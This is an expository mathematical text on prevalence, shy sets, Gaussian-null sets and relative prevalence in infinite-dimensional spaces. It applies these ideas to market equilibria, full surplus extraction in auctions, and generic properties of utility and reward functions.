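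The lower density is never greater than the upper density. If perturbations drawn from μ guarantee a probability of at least a, and perturbations drawn from ν guarantee a probability of at most b, then adding one independent perturbation of each kind gives a probability that satisfies both bounds, so a ≤ b. When the two densities are equal, Hunt and colleagues call the common value "relative prevalence". The name "density" avoids confusion with Anderson and Zame's different notion of relative prevalence.

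Shy sets have density 0 and prevalent sets have density 1. Other sets can have a density in between. For example, let S be the set of continuous functions f for which the fractional part of f(0) is less than 1/3. If we add a constant drawn uniformly from [0,1] to any continuous function, the result lies in S with probability 1/3, so S has density 1/3.

Density 0 is a weaker condition than shyness. Let S be a bounded set, and choose M points on a line, each farther from the others than the diameter of S. Every translate of S contains at most one of these points, so a point picked at random from them lies in the translate with probability at most 1/M. Since M can be as large as we like, S has density 0. The unit ball therefore has density 0, but it is not shy, because a shy set contains no ball. This is true even in Rⁿ, where the unit ball has positive volume but takes up a negligible share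 of the whole space. Sets of density 0 also do not meet the third demand on null sets, because the balls of radius 1, 2, 3, ... all have density 0 but together cover the space.

The utility functions with f(0) > f(1), which belong to people who prefer outcome 0 to outcome 1, form a half-space. The difference f(0) − f(1) is bounded on any compact set of functions, so adding a large enough multiple of x to all of them makes every difference negative, and subtracting a large enough multiple makes every difference positive. The adversary can therefore make the probability of the half-space either 0 or 1, whatever μ the player chooses. The half-space has lower density 0 and upper density 1, so it has no density.

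Replacing f by −f exchanges this half-space with the set where f(0) < f(1), and the functions with f(0) = f(1) are shy. This does not justify assigning the half-space 1/2 on the basis of prevalence, because the symmetry singles out zero as the centre of the space, while prevalence treats all starting points alike. A prior that is symmetric about zero does give the half-space probability 1/2 if ties have probability zero.

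Each set of real sequences with a fixed pattern of signs also has lower density 0 and upper density 1. It contains a translate of every compact set, so the adversary can always force a sequence into it. It also lies inside a half-space, so the adversary can always keep a sequence out. There are uncountably many of these disjoint sets, each with upper density 1, so upper densities cannot be fractions of the whole space.

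Hunt and colleagues also propose a weaker condition for a set to be non-negligible. They call S observable if some finite measure μ satisfies μ(S + v) > 0 for every v, and substantial if μ can be chosen with compact support. A set with positive lower density is substantial. In Rⁿ, a set is observable exactly when it contains a set of positive Lebesgue measure.

No observable Borel set S is shy. Suppose μ gives every translate of S positive measure and ν is a probability measure that gives every translate measure zero. By Fubini's theorem, (μ ∗ ν)(S) equals both the integral of μ(S − x) with respect to ν, which is positive, and the integral of ν(S − x) with respect to μ, which is zero. This is a contradiction.

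In a separable space, every non-empty open set is observable, because a measure with mass 2⁻ⁿ at the nth point of a countable dense subset gives every translate of the open set positive measure. The half-space f(0) > f(1) is therefore observable, but it is not substantial, because any compact set is disjoint from some translate of it.

Some sets are neither shy nor observable, such as the set S of real sequences with only positive entries. For any probability measure μ, choose compact sets Kₖ with μ(Kₖ) ≥ 1 − 1/k, and let v be a sequence whose nth entry vₙ is at least as large as the nth entry of every sequence in K₁, ..., Kₙ. A sequence in S + v cannot belong to any Kₖ, because its nth entry exceeds vₙ for every n. Hence μ(S + v) ≤ 1/k for every k, so μ(S + v) = 0 and no measure observes S. This does not make S shy, because v depends on μ.

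### Gaussian-null sets

A Borel set in Rᵏ has Lebesgue measure zero exactly when a non-degenerate Gaussian distribution gives it probability zero. In *Gaussian Null Sets and Differentiability of Lipschitz Map on Banach Spaces* (1978), Phelps used this equivalence to define null sets in a separable Banach space E. A probability measure on E is a non-degenerate Gaussian measure if, under that measure, every non-zero continuous linear map from E to R has a normal distribution with positive variance. For C([0,1]), one such map sends f to f(0) − f(1). A Borel set in E is Gaussian-null if every non-degenerate Gaussian measure on E gives it probability zero.

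No single measure has suitable null sets, so the definition of a Gaussian-null set uses the sets that are null for every measure in a family. A countable union of Gaussian-null sets is Gaussian-null because each measure in the family gives the union probability zero. This proof does not need the infinite convolution that the corresponding proof for shy sets requires.

Every Gaussian-null set B is shy. Let γ be any non-degenerate Gaussian measure. Translating γ by a fixed vector changes its mean but not its covariance, so the translated measure is also a non-degenerate Gaussian measure and gives B probability zero. Therefore γ gives every translate of B probability zero, which means that γ is transverse to B.

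The converse is false. Let K be the set of sequences in ℓ² with |xₙ| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ for every n. It is compact and therefore shy. Drawing the entries xₙ independently from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 4⁻ⁿ gives a non-degenerate Gaussian measure on ℓ². The nth entry satisfies the bound unless it is more than 2ⁿ standard deviations from zero. The probability of satisfying it is about 0.954 for the first entry, about 0.9999 for the second, and even closer to 1 for later entries. The random sequence therefore lies in the shy set K with probability about 95%.

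Phelps places uncountably many disjoint cubes of this kind in ℓ², none of them Gaussian-null, so Gaussian-null sets also violate the countable chain condition. In a note added in proof, 16 years before Dougherty's paper, he reports that Ryll-Nardzewski had answered Christensen's question about the chain condition for Haar-null sets.

The stricter definition changes the status of several examples. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a proper closed subspace of E lies in the zero set of some non-zero continuous linear map, so it is Gaussian-null. In particular, f(0) ≠ f(1) with probability one under every non-degenerate Gaussian prior. This argument does not work for dense subspaces, such as the Hölder continuous functions. A Brownian path that starts from an independent, normally distributed value is Hölder continuous with probability one, and its distribution is a non-degenerate Gaussian measure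 on C([0,1]), so the Hölder continuous functions are not Gaussian-null.

Not even Hunt's theorem on nowhere differentiable functions meets this standard. Consider the random power series

Z₀ + Z₁x + Z₂x²/2! + Z₃x³/3! + ...,

where the Zₙ are independent standard normal numbers. Its distribution on C([0,1]) is also a non-degenerate Gaussian measure, yet the series has derivatives of every order with probability one. Gaussian priors therefore disagree about whether a continuous function is likely to have a derivative anywhere. The statement that almost every continuous function has none is true for prevalence because the definition requires only one suitable random perturbation.

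A Gaussian-null set need not have probability zero under other priors. For example, the set of functions with f(0) = f(1) is Gaussian-null, but it has probability one when f(x) = cx(1 − x) with c uniform on [0,1].

Aronszajn had introduced another class of null sets two years before Phelps. A Borel set A is Aronszajn-null if, for every sequence of non-zero vectors a₁, a₂, a₃, ... whose linear combinations are dense in E, we can divide A into Borel sets A₁, A₂, A₃, ... such that every line parallel to aₙ meets Aₙ in a set of length zero. We cannot choose the directions aₙ, but each has to work only for its own piece Aₙ, whereas with a one-dimensional probe we choose a single direction that has to work for all of A.

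Phelps proved that every Aronszajn-null set A is Gaussian-null. For any non-degenerate Gaussian measure with mean zero, he finds directions e₁, e₂, e₃, ... whose linear combinations are dense and along which the coordinates of a random point are independent and normally distributed. Since A is Aronszajn-null, it can be divided into pieces, one piece Aₙ for each direction eₙ, so that every line parallel to eₙ meets Aₙ in a set of length zero. If we know every coordinate except the nth, the point lies on one of these lines. Its nth coordinate is normally distributed, so the point is in Aₙ with probability zero. This holds for every n, so A also has probability zero. The result for other means follows by translation.

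Phelps did not know whether the converse was true, and Shi still listed it as an open problem in 1997. Csörnyei (1999), in *Aronszajn null and Gaussian null sets coincide*, proved the converse for every separable Banach space. She also proved that both classes coincide with the cube-null sets, whose definition replaces the Gaussian measures with the distributions of sums a + t₁e₁ + t₂e₂ + ..., where the tₙ are independent and uniform on [0,1], the linear combinations of the eₙ are dense, and the lengths of the eₙ have a finite sum. So a set that has probability zero under every non-degenerate Gaussian prior also has probability zero under every prior of this form.

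Duda and Tsaban (2010), in *Null Sets and Games in Banach Spaces*, recount that Christensen, Aronszajn, Phelps and Mankiewicz independently studied how to extend Rademacher's theorem to Banach spaces, each with a different notion of null set. Christensen's notion is strictly the most permissive of the four. Aronszajn's theorem implies that, outside a Gaussian-null set, a real-valued Lipschitz function on a separable Banach space has directional derivatives that depend linearly and continuously on the direction.

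For example, the norm on ℓ¹, which is the sum of the absolute values of a sequence's entries, has such a derivative wherever all the entries are non-zero. For each n, the sequences whose nth entry is zero form a proper closed subspace, which is Gaussian-null, and the exceptions lie in the union of these countably many subspaces. The norm therefore has such a derivative with probability one under every non-degenerate Gaussian prior, and at almost every point in the sense of prevalence.

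## Relative prevalence: "almost every" inside a restricted class

Economists rarely allow every continuous utility function in a model. They usually assume that people prefer more to less, which makes the function increasing, or that people never prefer a gamble to its average outcome, which makes it concave (no chord rises above the graph). A person's endowment, the goods or income they start with, also cannot be negative.

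Such a class of functions is often shy in the surrounding space. The increasing functions are shy in C([0,1]) because almost every continuous function is monotone on no interval. The concave functions are shy for the same reason, since a concave function is monotone on each side of its maximum. The non-negative functions contain a ball in C([0,1]), but they are shy in L², the space of square-integrable functions on [0,1]. If s is drawn uniformly from [0,1], subtracting the spike |x − s|^(−1/4) from any function f in L² gives a non-negative function with probability zero. Otherwise the result would be non-negative for all s in a set A of positive length, and f would be at least as large as each of these spikes almost everywhere. Applying this to countably many values of s that are dense in A would make f infinite at almost every point of A, which is impossible because f is square-integrable.

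Every subset of a shy class is shy. So if a class is shy, the members that have a given property and the members that lack it are both negligible in the whole space, and a theorem about almost every function implies nothing about the class. For example, almost every continuous function is nowhere differentiable, but every concave function has a derivative at all but countably many points.

### Why the perturbation needs room

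Let D be a convex class, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. If we define small subsets of D by keeping the 1992 definition and requiring the random perturbation to lie in D, the proof that two small sets have a small union fails, as Ott and Yorke explain. The proof adds two independent perturbations, whose sum can lie outside D. For instance, if D consists of the functions with values between 0 and 1, the sum can reach 2.

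The conclusion can fail too, even if the perturbations are arbitrarily small. Ott and Yorke construct a class that is the union of two sets, both of which would count as small. Let U be an open dense subset of [0,1] with length less than 1, such as the union of short intervals around the rationals. Let f be 0 on U and 1 elsewhere, and let fₛ be f shifted to the right by s, wrapping around from 1 to 0. Let K be the set of all fₛ, and let D be the smallest closed convex set in L¹ that contains K.

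The example depends on the lemma that a non-negative function h is zero almost everywhere if it lies below fₛ for every s in a set A of positive length. Otherwise h would be positive on a set B of positive length, and b − s (wrapping around where necessary) would lie outside U for almost all b in B and s in A. If we draw b and s independently and uniformly from B and A, there is an interval in which every subinterval contains b − s with positive probability. Since U is open and dense, it contains one of these subintervals, so b − s lies in U with positive probability, which is a contradiction.

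The perturbation is fₛ, with s drawn uniformly from [0,1]. Suppose some translate (D \ K) + g contains fₛ with positive probability, so that fₛ − g belongs to D \ K for all s in a set of positive length.

1. Members of D are non-negative, so g lies below all these fₛ. By the lemma, g is nowhere positive, apart from a set of length zero.
2. All members of D have the same integral as f, so g has integral zero. Hence g = 0.
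3. So fₛ itself belongs to D \ K, which is false because fₛ is in K.

This measure therefore gives every translate of D \ K probability zero. For K, we can use the perturbation ⅓fₛ + ⅔f₁₋ₛ. A similar argument leaves only the case g = 0, and for all but finitely many s this perturbation takes the value ⅓ or ⅔ on a set of positive length, which no member of K does. So K and D \ K would both be small, although together they make up D. Requiring small perturbations would not prevent this, because drawing s from a short interval [0, ε] makes the perturbations arbitrarily close to one another.

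In the game against an adversary, the perturbations here take up so much of D that the sum stays in D with positive probability only if the adversary picks zero as the starting function. The adversary therefore has no real choice, and the condition on translates excludes almost nothing.

### Anderson and Zame's definition

Anderson and Zame require perturbations that leave room in D. Let X be a vector space in which addition and scaling are continuous, and let D be a convex subset of X whose topology comes from a complete metric. Choose a point c in D. A universally measurable subset E of D is shy in D at c if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every neighbourhood W of 0, there is a probability measure μ with compact support such that:

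1. the support of μ lies in c + δ(D − c), the copy of D that results from shrinking D towards c by the factor δ;
2. the support of μ also lies in c + W;
3. μ(E + x) = 0 for every x in X.

Any other subset of D is shy in D if it is contained in a universally measurable set that is shy in D. A subset of D is prevalent in D if its complement in D is shy in D. The choice of c makes no difference, because a set that is shy at one point of D is shy at every point, as Anderson and Zame prove.

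The shrinking condition keeps sums of perturbations inside the class. If y₁, y₂, y₃, ... belong to D, then

c + ½(y₁ − c) + ¼(y₂ − c) + ⅛(y₃ − c) + ...

is a weighted average of members of D, and each partial sum is one too, with the remaining weight on c. So one can combine infinitely many perturbations without leaving D, provided that the sum converges in D. The neighbourhood condition ensures this by letting one choose each perturbation small enough in view of the earlier ones.

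The definition needs the neighbourhood condition as well as the shrinking. In the cone L¹₊ of non-negative functions in L¹, shrinking towards c = 0 changes nothing, since δL¹₊ = L¹₊. Let Eₙ be the set of functions in L¹₊ whose integral over [0, 1/n] is at most 1. Every function in L¹₊ belongs to some Eₙ, because its integral over [0, 1/n] tends to zero. Ott and Yorke show that each Eₙ would count as small without the neighbourhood condition, so the whole cone would be a countable union of small sets.

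A simplified version of the argument uses a function f with integral 3 that is constant on a closed, nowhere dense subset of [0, 1/n] and zero elsewhere. For all small enough shifts s, fₛ still has integral at least 2 over [0, 1/n]. If fₛ − g belonged to Eₙ for a positive-measure set of such s, the lemma would again imply that g is nowhere positive. But then fₛ − g would have integral at least 2 over [0, 1/n], which is too large for Eₙ.

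The neighbourhood condition excludes these measures. If W contains only functions whose integrals are less than 1 in absolute value, every admissible perturbation at c = 0 belongs to Eₙ, so no admissible measure gives Eₙ probability zero.

Under both conditions on the support, relative versions of the five axioms hold. No non-empty, relatively open subset of D is shy in D, and the axioms about subsets and countable unions hold with "shy in D" in place of "shy". In the translation axiom, both sets shift, so if E is shy in D, then E + x is shy in D + x. For every D in Rⁿ with non-empty interior, a subset of D is shy in D exactly when it has Lebesgue measure zero. If D is the whole space, a Borel set is shy in D exactly when it is shy under the 1992 definition.

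### A segment inside the class

As in the unrestricted case, a finite-dimensional subspace P is often enough to prove that a set E is shy in D. Anderson and Zame call E finitely shy in D if some translate of D meets P in a set of positive volume while every translate of E meets P in a set of volume zero. D only has to contain a piece of positive volume parallel to P, not all of P. This piece is convex, so it contains a small ball around some point c, and the uniform distribution on a still smaller ball satisfies all three conditions. So every set that is finitely shy in D is shy in D.

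For example, let D be the concave functions in C([0,1]), and let t be a rational number between 0 and 1. The functions −λ|x − t| with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 form a segment in D. For any continuous f, at most one of the functions f − λ|x − t| has a derivative at t, because the difference between two of them has a kink there. So the concave functions with a derivative at t are shy in D. Since there are countably many rationals, almost every function in D has a kink at every rational point between 0 and 1. Such a function has no straight pieces, so a person who has it as a utility function strictly prefers the average outcome of any genuine gamble to the gamble itself.

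The result is different for residual sets within the same class. For each n, the concave functions whose slope drops by at least 1/n at some point between 1/n and 1 − 1/n form a closed set. This set has no interior in D, because the concave polynomials, which have no kinks, are dense in D. The concave functions with no kinks between 0 and 1 therefore form a residual set in D.

### Endowments that allow an equilibrium

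The two notions also differ on whether markets typically have an equilibrium, that is, prices at which demand equals supply. Ott and Yorke describe Breeden's continuous-time capital asset pricing model as the standard model of its field. It has n agents, and agent i has an endowment eᵢ in L²₊, the set of non-negative square-integrable functions. We can think of this endowment as income that depends on the date and the state of the world. Araujo and Monteiro proved that the endowments for which an equilibrium exists form a meager subset of (L²₊)ⁿ, so in the topological sense most endowments have no equilibrium.

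Duffie and Zame, however, proved that an equilibrium exists whenever the total endowment is bounded away from zero, that is, exceeds some positive constant at almost all dates and in almost all states. Anderson and Zame showed that this condition holds for almost every endowment in (L²₊)ⁿ. The proof uses the line through **1**, the endowment that gives every agent one unit at every date and in every state. Let E be the set of endowments in (L²₊)ⁿ whose total is not bounded away from zero.

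1. Suppose that the line meets some translate E + x in two points, t₁**1** = w₁ + x and t₂**1** = w₂ + x, where w₁ and w₂ belong to E and t₁ > t₂.
2. Subtracting gives w₁ = w₂ + (t₁ − t₂)**1**.
3. Since w₂ is non-negative, w₁ gives every agent at least t₁ − t₂ at every date and in every state. Its total is therefore bounded away from zero, so w₁ cannot belong to E.
4. Hence every translate of E contains at most one point of the line, and so has length zero on it. The cone (L²₊)ⁿ contains t**1** for every t ≥ 0, so E is finitely shy in the cone.

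Unrestricted prevalence could not have given this result. The cone is shy in the whole space, so the set of endowments that satisfy Duffie and Zame's condition and the set of those that violate it are both shy there.

The set of endowments that satisfy the condition is also meager in the cone. For each k, the endowments whose total is at least 1/k form a closed set. This set has empty interior, because removing everyone's income on an event of tiny probability takes the endowments out of the set but hardly changes them in L² distance. The proof of prevalence instead perturbs endowments by giving everyone a small guaranteed income.

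The condition is prevalent, but it can still fail in a particular model. For instance, a lognormally distributed total income has no positive lower bound, so it belongs to E. If an economist assumes such an income, Duffie and Zame's theorem does not apply, though an equilibrium may still exist.

Economists also study whether equilibria are isolated, often using transversality theorems. *A prevalent transversality theorem for Lipschitz functions* (2006) proves such a theorem for equations whose parameters range over a convex, possibly infinite-dimensional set.

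### Auctions and the choice of class

The answer can also depend on which class one chooses. In a dispute about auctions, it depends both on the class and on the choice between prevalence and category. Suppose a seller offers one object to several bidders who know their own valuations. Full surplus extraction means that the seller's expected revenue equals the expected highest valuation, so the bidders gain nothing from their private information.

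To extract the surplus, the seller exploits differences between the beliefs that bidders with different valuations hold about their rivals. For example, a bidder who values the object at 1 might assign probability ⅓ to facing a high-value rival, while a bidder who values it at 2 assigns probability ⅔. The seller can require anyone who reports a value of 1 to accept a bet that pays k if the rival reports a low value and costs 2k if the rival reports a high one. This bet is fair for a low-value bidder, but a high-value bidder expects to lose k on it. Pretending to have a low value saves at most 1, so any k above 1 deters it, and the seller can charge both kinds of bidder their full valuation. If both had the same beliefs, every bet would be worth the same to both, so a high-value bidder could imitate a low-value one and keep the difference.

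A bidder's type consists of a valuation and a belief about the other bidders' types. A prior is a joint distribution of types that is consistent with these beliefs. Crémer and McLean showed that when each bidder has a fixed, finite number of types, the seller can extract the full surplus if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs of the same bidder's other types. With two types, it is enough that their beliefs differ. For two bidders with two types each, a prior is a 2 × 2 matrix of probabilities with rows (a, b) and (c, d). The row bidder's two types have the same beliefs exactly when ad = bc, which is true only for a set of matrices with measure zero, so full extraction is generic in such classes.

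In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) reach the opposite conclusion for convex classes. They argue that if a seller could hold either of two priors, the seller could also hold a mixture of them. In a mixture of two 2 × 2 priors with different beliefs, the bidders know which prior applies but the seller does not, so each bidder can have four types. The set of priors with a fixed number of types is therefore not convex.

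A prior is revealing if a bidder's beliefs determine the bidder's valuation under it. Heifetz and Neeman's theorem covers every convex class D of priors that has a suitable complete metric and contains at least one non-revealing prior. Extracting a bidder's whole surplus requires a revealing prior, and they show that a mixture of priors is revealing only if both of its components are. The revealing priors in D thus form a proper face F of D, meaning a convex subset, smaller than D, that contains both components of every mixture it contains.

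Every proper Borel face is finitely shy in D. Choose f in F and g in D but not in F, and consider the line in the direction g − f. If it met a translate of F twice, there would be f₁ and f₂ in F and a number r > 0 with f₁ − f₂ = r(g − f). Rearranging and dividing by 1 + r gives

(f₁ + rf)/(1 + r) = (f₂ + rg)/(1 + r).

The left side is a mixture of members of F, so it belongs to F. The right side is a mixture of f₂ and g, so g would also have to belong to F, which is a contradiction.

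The main application is to all priors on the universal type space, which contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs about valuations, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Heifetz and Neeman also apply the theorem to priors with finite support. This set is not complete under total variation (the largest difference between two priors' probabilities for any event), although they describe it as complete. A mixture of infinitely many such priors with disjoint supports, weighted ½, ¼, ⅛, ..., has infinite support but is a limit of priors with finite support.

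The gap matters because a countable union of finitely shy sets may not be finitely shy in this class, as happened for polynomials. For each n, the priors supported on at most n points form a finitely shy set. The proof uses the line through two priors whose disjoint supports have more than 2n points in total. Each translate of this line meets the set at most once, because two members of the set differ on at most 2n points. The union of these sets over all n contains every finite prior. The result that the revealing priors form a proper face still holds, since it does not use a metric.

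*Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction* (Chen and Xiong 2013) also considers all priors on the universal type space, but concludes that full extraction is generic in the topological sense. According to *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction* (Gizatulina and Hellwig 2017), Chen and Xiong show that the priors permitting extraction form a residual set under weak convergence. A prior permits extraction if, for every ε > 0, some mechanism loses at most ε of the expected surplus. Such priors are dense by Crémer and McLean's result, since finite priors are dense. For each ε, a seller who may exclude individual bidders can adjust a mechanism that works for one of these finite priors so that it works for all nearby priors. This gives an open dense set for each ε, and the intersection over ε = 1, ½, ⅓, ... is residual.

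The result depends on which priors count as close. The *Supplement to "Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction"* (2013) proves that extraction remains generic under a finer topology, in which close priors must also have close supports. Under total variation, however, extraction is non-generic even in the topological sense. In the supplement's example, one bidder always has value 0, and the other has value 1 or ½ with equal probability and the same beliefs in both cases. Any prior that gives these types positive probability prevents full extraction. The set of such priors is open under total variation, and it is dense because mixing a small weight of the example into any prior produces one. The set is not open under weak convergence, since one can move the probability to slightly different types whose beliefs reveal their valuations.

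The same example shows that the two main results are compatible. The priors that give its types probability zero form a proper face, so by Heifetz and Neeman's argument they are shy in the class of all priors. All the priors that permit extraction belong to this face, so they form a set that is shy in that class as well as residual under weak convergence.

Neither result measures how much the seller loses. If a prior permits full extraction, mixing in the example with weight one billionth makes full extraction impossible, but the seller loses at most one billionth of the highest possible valuation. Heifetz and Neeman conjecture that, for small ε, the set of priors that let the seller extract at least a share 1 − ε of the surplus is not shy, and neither is the set of remaining priors. Chen and Xiong's open sets support the first half of the conjecture, since no non-empty open set is shy in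 the class.

Gizatulina and Hellwig fix a space of types and vary the functions that assign valuations and beliefs to them. They find that a residual set of these functions permits extraction to within any ε for every type, not just on average. They still agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in practice because, in their view, a seller will hardly ever know the bidders' beliefs precisely enough to design the bets.

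## What holds for almost every utility function

In the auction theorems, the answer depended on which priors the model admits. For utility functions, it depends on the set of outcomes and on which functions on that set count as utility functions, so a claim about "almost every utility function" can be true in one function space and false in another.

### Choosing the space

With n outcomes, the space is Rⁿ, where shy sets are the sets of volume zero.

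If the outcomes are 1, 2, 3, ..., we can let every real sequence count as a utility function. The space of these sequences is complete under the metric that sums min(1, |uₙ − vₙ|)/2ⁿ over all n. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives outcome n if this takes n tosses. The expected utility is u₁/2 + u₂/4 + u₃/8 + ..., provided that the sum converges absolutely. Let h = (2, 4, 8, ...). If the sum converged absolutely for both u + λh and u + μh, it would also do so for their difference, (λ − μ)h. But every term of the sum for (λ − μ)h equals λ − μ, so λ = μ. The line through h is therefore a probe, and this lottery has no expected utility for almost every sequence u. The same argument works for any given lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes, with 1/pₙ in place of 2ⁿ whenever outcome n has positive probability pₙ.

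Bounded sequences avoid this problem. They form a complete but non-separable space under the largest-gap distance, and every lottery has an expected utility. However, some of them, such as 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., have no best outcome, and the set of these is not negligible. To see this, let K be a compact set of bounded sequences.

1. There are places n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < ... along which the entries of every u in K converge to a limit L(u). A diagonal argument finds such places for a countable dense subset of K. They work for all of K because, for each ε > 0, every member of K lies within ε of one of finitely many members.
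2. For the same reason, the convergence is uniform. If εⱼ is the largest distance between the entry in place nⱼ and its limit for any u in K, then εⱼ tends to zero.
3. Let M be larger than the absolute value of every entry in K. Let v have the entry M − 2εⱼ − 1/j in place nⱼ and −M everywhere else.
4. For every u in K, the entries of u + v in the places nⱼ tend to L(u) + M without reaching it, and all other entries stay well below that. So u + v has no best outcome.

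The set of sequences without a best outcome therefore contains a translate of every compact set, so it is not shy. The set of sequences with a best outcome is not shy either, since it contains the ball of radius 1/3 around (1, 0, 0, ...). So neither having a best outcome nor lacking one is a prevalent property of utility functions in this space.

The 1992 definition does not apply to the space of all functions on an uncountable set of outcomes with the product topology, because no metric gives this topology. Every neighbourhood of the zero function contains one that restricts the values at only finitely many outcomes. If a metric gave the topology, we could choose such a neighbourhood inside the ball of radius 1/n around zero for each n. Together, these neighbourhoods would restrict only countably many outcomes, so there would be an outcome x that none of them restricts, and every ball would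 contain functions with arbitrarily large values at x. But the functions with |f(x)| < 1 form a neighbourhood of zero, so they would have to contain one of the balls, which is a contradiction.

The largest-gap distance does not help, because it makes scaling discontinuous. If f is unbounded, f/n is infinitely far from zero for every n. Restricting the space to bounded functions avoids this, but maxima may again fail to exist. Most of what follows therefore concerns C(X), where X is a compact metric space, or Cᵏ([0,1]), the space of functions with k continuous derivatives, whose distance also compares the derivatives.

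### From utility functions to preferences

The utility functions u and 3u + 5 represent the same preferences over lotteries. A set of preferences therefore corresponds to a set S of utility functions that contains au + b whenever it contains u, for every a > 0 and every real b. We can call the set of preferences negligible if S is shy.

The set S contains all the shifted and rescaled copies of its functions, not just one representative for each preference, such as the utility function with lowest value 0 and highest value 1. Functions normalized in this way form a shy set in C(X), because adding a constant λ to a function makes its lowest value 0 for only one λ. If S contained only normalized functions, it would therefore always count as negligible.

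Removing only the constant does not affect whether S is shy. Let V₀ be the subspace of functions that are zero at some fixed outcome x₀. If S is a Borel set, it is shy in C(X) exactly when S ∩ V₀ is shy in V₀. Any measure on V₀ that is transverse to S ∩ V₀ is also transverse to S, because every translate of S meets V₀ in a translate of S ∩ V₀. Conversely, if random perturbations p show that S is shy, the perturbations p − p(x₀) show that S ∩ V₀ is shy.

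With finitely many outcomes, one can also remove the scale. In polar coordinates, S has volume zero exactly when the directions of its members have area zero on the unit sphere. This does not work in C(X), which has no uniform measure from which to derive such an area.

Some earlier examples say nothing about preferences. Adding a constant to f can turn f(0) from a Liouville number into another number, so the functions for which f(0) is a Liouville number do not correspond to a set of preferences. A similar example does. If f(0) ≠ f(1), let

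p = (f(1/2) − f(0)) / (f(1) − f(0)).

When p lies between 0 and 1, a person with utility function f is indifferent between half the prize for certain and a chance p of the whole prize. Shifting or rescaling f does not change p. The functions for which p is a Liouville number form a residual set, because p depends continuously on f and small changes to f(1/2) can move p in either direction. But this set is also shy. If g is continuous with g(0) = g(1) = 0 and g(1/2) = 1, adding λg to f changes p by λ/(f(1) − f(0)), so p is a Liouville number only for a set of λ of length zero.

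### One best outcome

A continuous function on a compact set X has a maximum, but it may reach that maximum at several points. Almost every f in C(X) reaches its maximum at only one point.

1. Consider the closed balls in X with rational radii and centres in some countable dense subset. If f has two best outcomes x and y, there are disjoint balls A and B in this family that contain x and y respectively. So f has the same maximum on A as on B.
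2. For a given disjoint pair A and B, let g(x) = d(x, B)/(d(x, A) + d(x, B)), where d(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest point of A. This function is continuous, equal to 1 on A and equal to 0 on B.
3. Adding λg to f raises the maximum on A by λ and leaves the maximum on B unchanged. The two are equal for only one λ.
4. The functions with equal maxima on A and B form a closed set, so the line through g shows that they are shy. There are only countably many pairs of balls, so the functions with more than one best outcome are shy too.

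For example, |x − 1/2| has two best outcomes on [0,1], 0 and 1. Adding ax gives a function with value 1/2 at 0 and 1/2 + a at 1. This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at an endpoint. The best outcome is therefore 1 if a > 0 and 0 if a < 0, with a tie only if a = 0. A unique best outcome may be better by only a tiny margin. If a is one billionth, outcome 1 is better than outcome 0 by one billionth.

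The proof uses a different probe for each pair of balls, but on [0,1] the line of functions λx works for all pairs. For any continuous f, let M(λ) be the maximum of f(x) + λx over all x. As a maximum of linear functions of λ, M is convex. If x is a best outcome at λ₀, then M(λ) ≥ M(λ₀) + (λ − λ₀)x for all λ, so the graph of M lies on or above a line of slope x and meets it at λ₀. Two best outcomes give two such lines with different slopes, so M has a kink at λ₀. A convex function on the line has at most countably many kinks, so ties occur for at most countably many λ. In the numerical example, M(a) is the larger of 1/2 and 1/2 + a. Its slope jumps at a = 0 from 0 to 1, which are the two tied outcomes.

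This argument also works in higher dimensions, because a convex function on Rᵐ is differentiable at Lebesgue almost every point. If a continuous map from X to Rᵐ is one-to-one, its m coordinates span a probe. Hunt and colleagues recall Menger's theorem of 1926, which provides such a map with m = 2d + 1 when X has topological dimension d. For bundles of three goods, with quantities between 0 and 1, the three quantities can serve as these coordinates. So if a model adds a linear term in the quantities to any fixed utility function, and the prior on the three coefficients has a density, the best bundle is unique with probability one.

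Hunt and colleagues' theorem about derivatives implies that, for almost every twice continuously differentiable function f on [0,1], the first and second derivatives are never both zero at the same point. At a best outcome x* inside the interval, the first derivative is zero, so the second must be negative. Missing x* by a small distance h therefore lowers utility by about |f″(x*)|h²/2. No similar estimate holds in C([0,1]), where almost every function is nowhere differentiable.

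### Comparing lotteries and policies

If p and q are different lotteries on X, some continuous function g has different expected values under them. Adding λg to a utility function f changes the difference between the lotteries' expected utilities by λ times a non-zero number, so the expected utilities are equal for only one λ. Therefore, under almost every utility function, one lottery has strictly higher expected utility than the other.

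For instance, half the prize for certain and a coin toss for all of it have the same expected utility when f(1/2) = ½f(0) + ½f(1). The line through x² is a probe because x² has expected value 1/4 under the first lottery and 1/2 under the second. The line through x would not work, because x has expected value 1/2 under both.

Any given pair of different lotteries is tied only for a set of utility functions of volume zero, but the pair must be fixed before the utility function is chosen. Every utility function on three outcomes makes some pair of different lotteries tied. For example, if u(a) > u(b) > u(c), then outcome b is tied with the lottery that yields a with probability (u(b) − u(c))/(u(a) − u(c)) and c otherwise.

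The same reasoning applies to decisions over time. Suppose an agent moves from state to state, and a reward function r gives each state a real number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + ..., where sₜ is the state at time t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With finitely many states, we can group the terms by state:

value = Σ r(s)d(s), where d(s) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s).

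Here d(s) is the policy's discounted number of visits to state s. These numbers add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying them by 1 − γ gives a lottery over states. Two policies with different discounted visits are therefore tied for almost no reward function. The same is true of continuous reward functions on a compact metric space of states, where d is a measure.

Let γ = 0.9. Suppose one policy moves from the starting state to B and stays there, which gives 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9 discounted visits to B. Another policy moves to A, then to C, and stays there, which gives 0.9 discounted visits to A and 8.1 to C. The two are tied only if r(B) = 0.1r(A) + 0.9r(C), which is a plane in the three-dimensional space of these rewards. But two policies that differ only in states that neither ever reaches have the same discounted visits, so they are tied for every reward function.

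When there are uncountably many options, avoiding ties between given pairs does not guarantee a unique best choice, but the convexity argument still works. Let D be a set of lotteries on X that is closed under limits, where a sequence of lotteries converges if the expected value of every continuous function does. For f in C(X), let M(f) be the highest expected utility that a lottery in D achieves.

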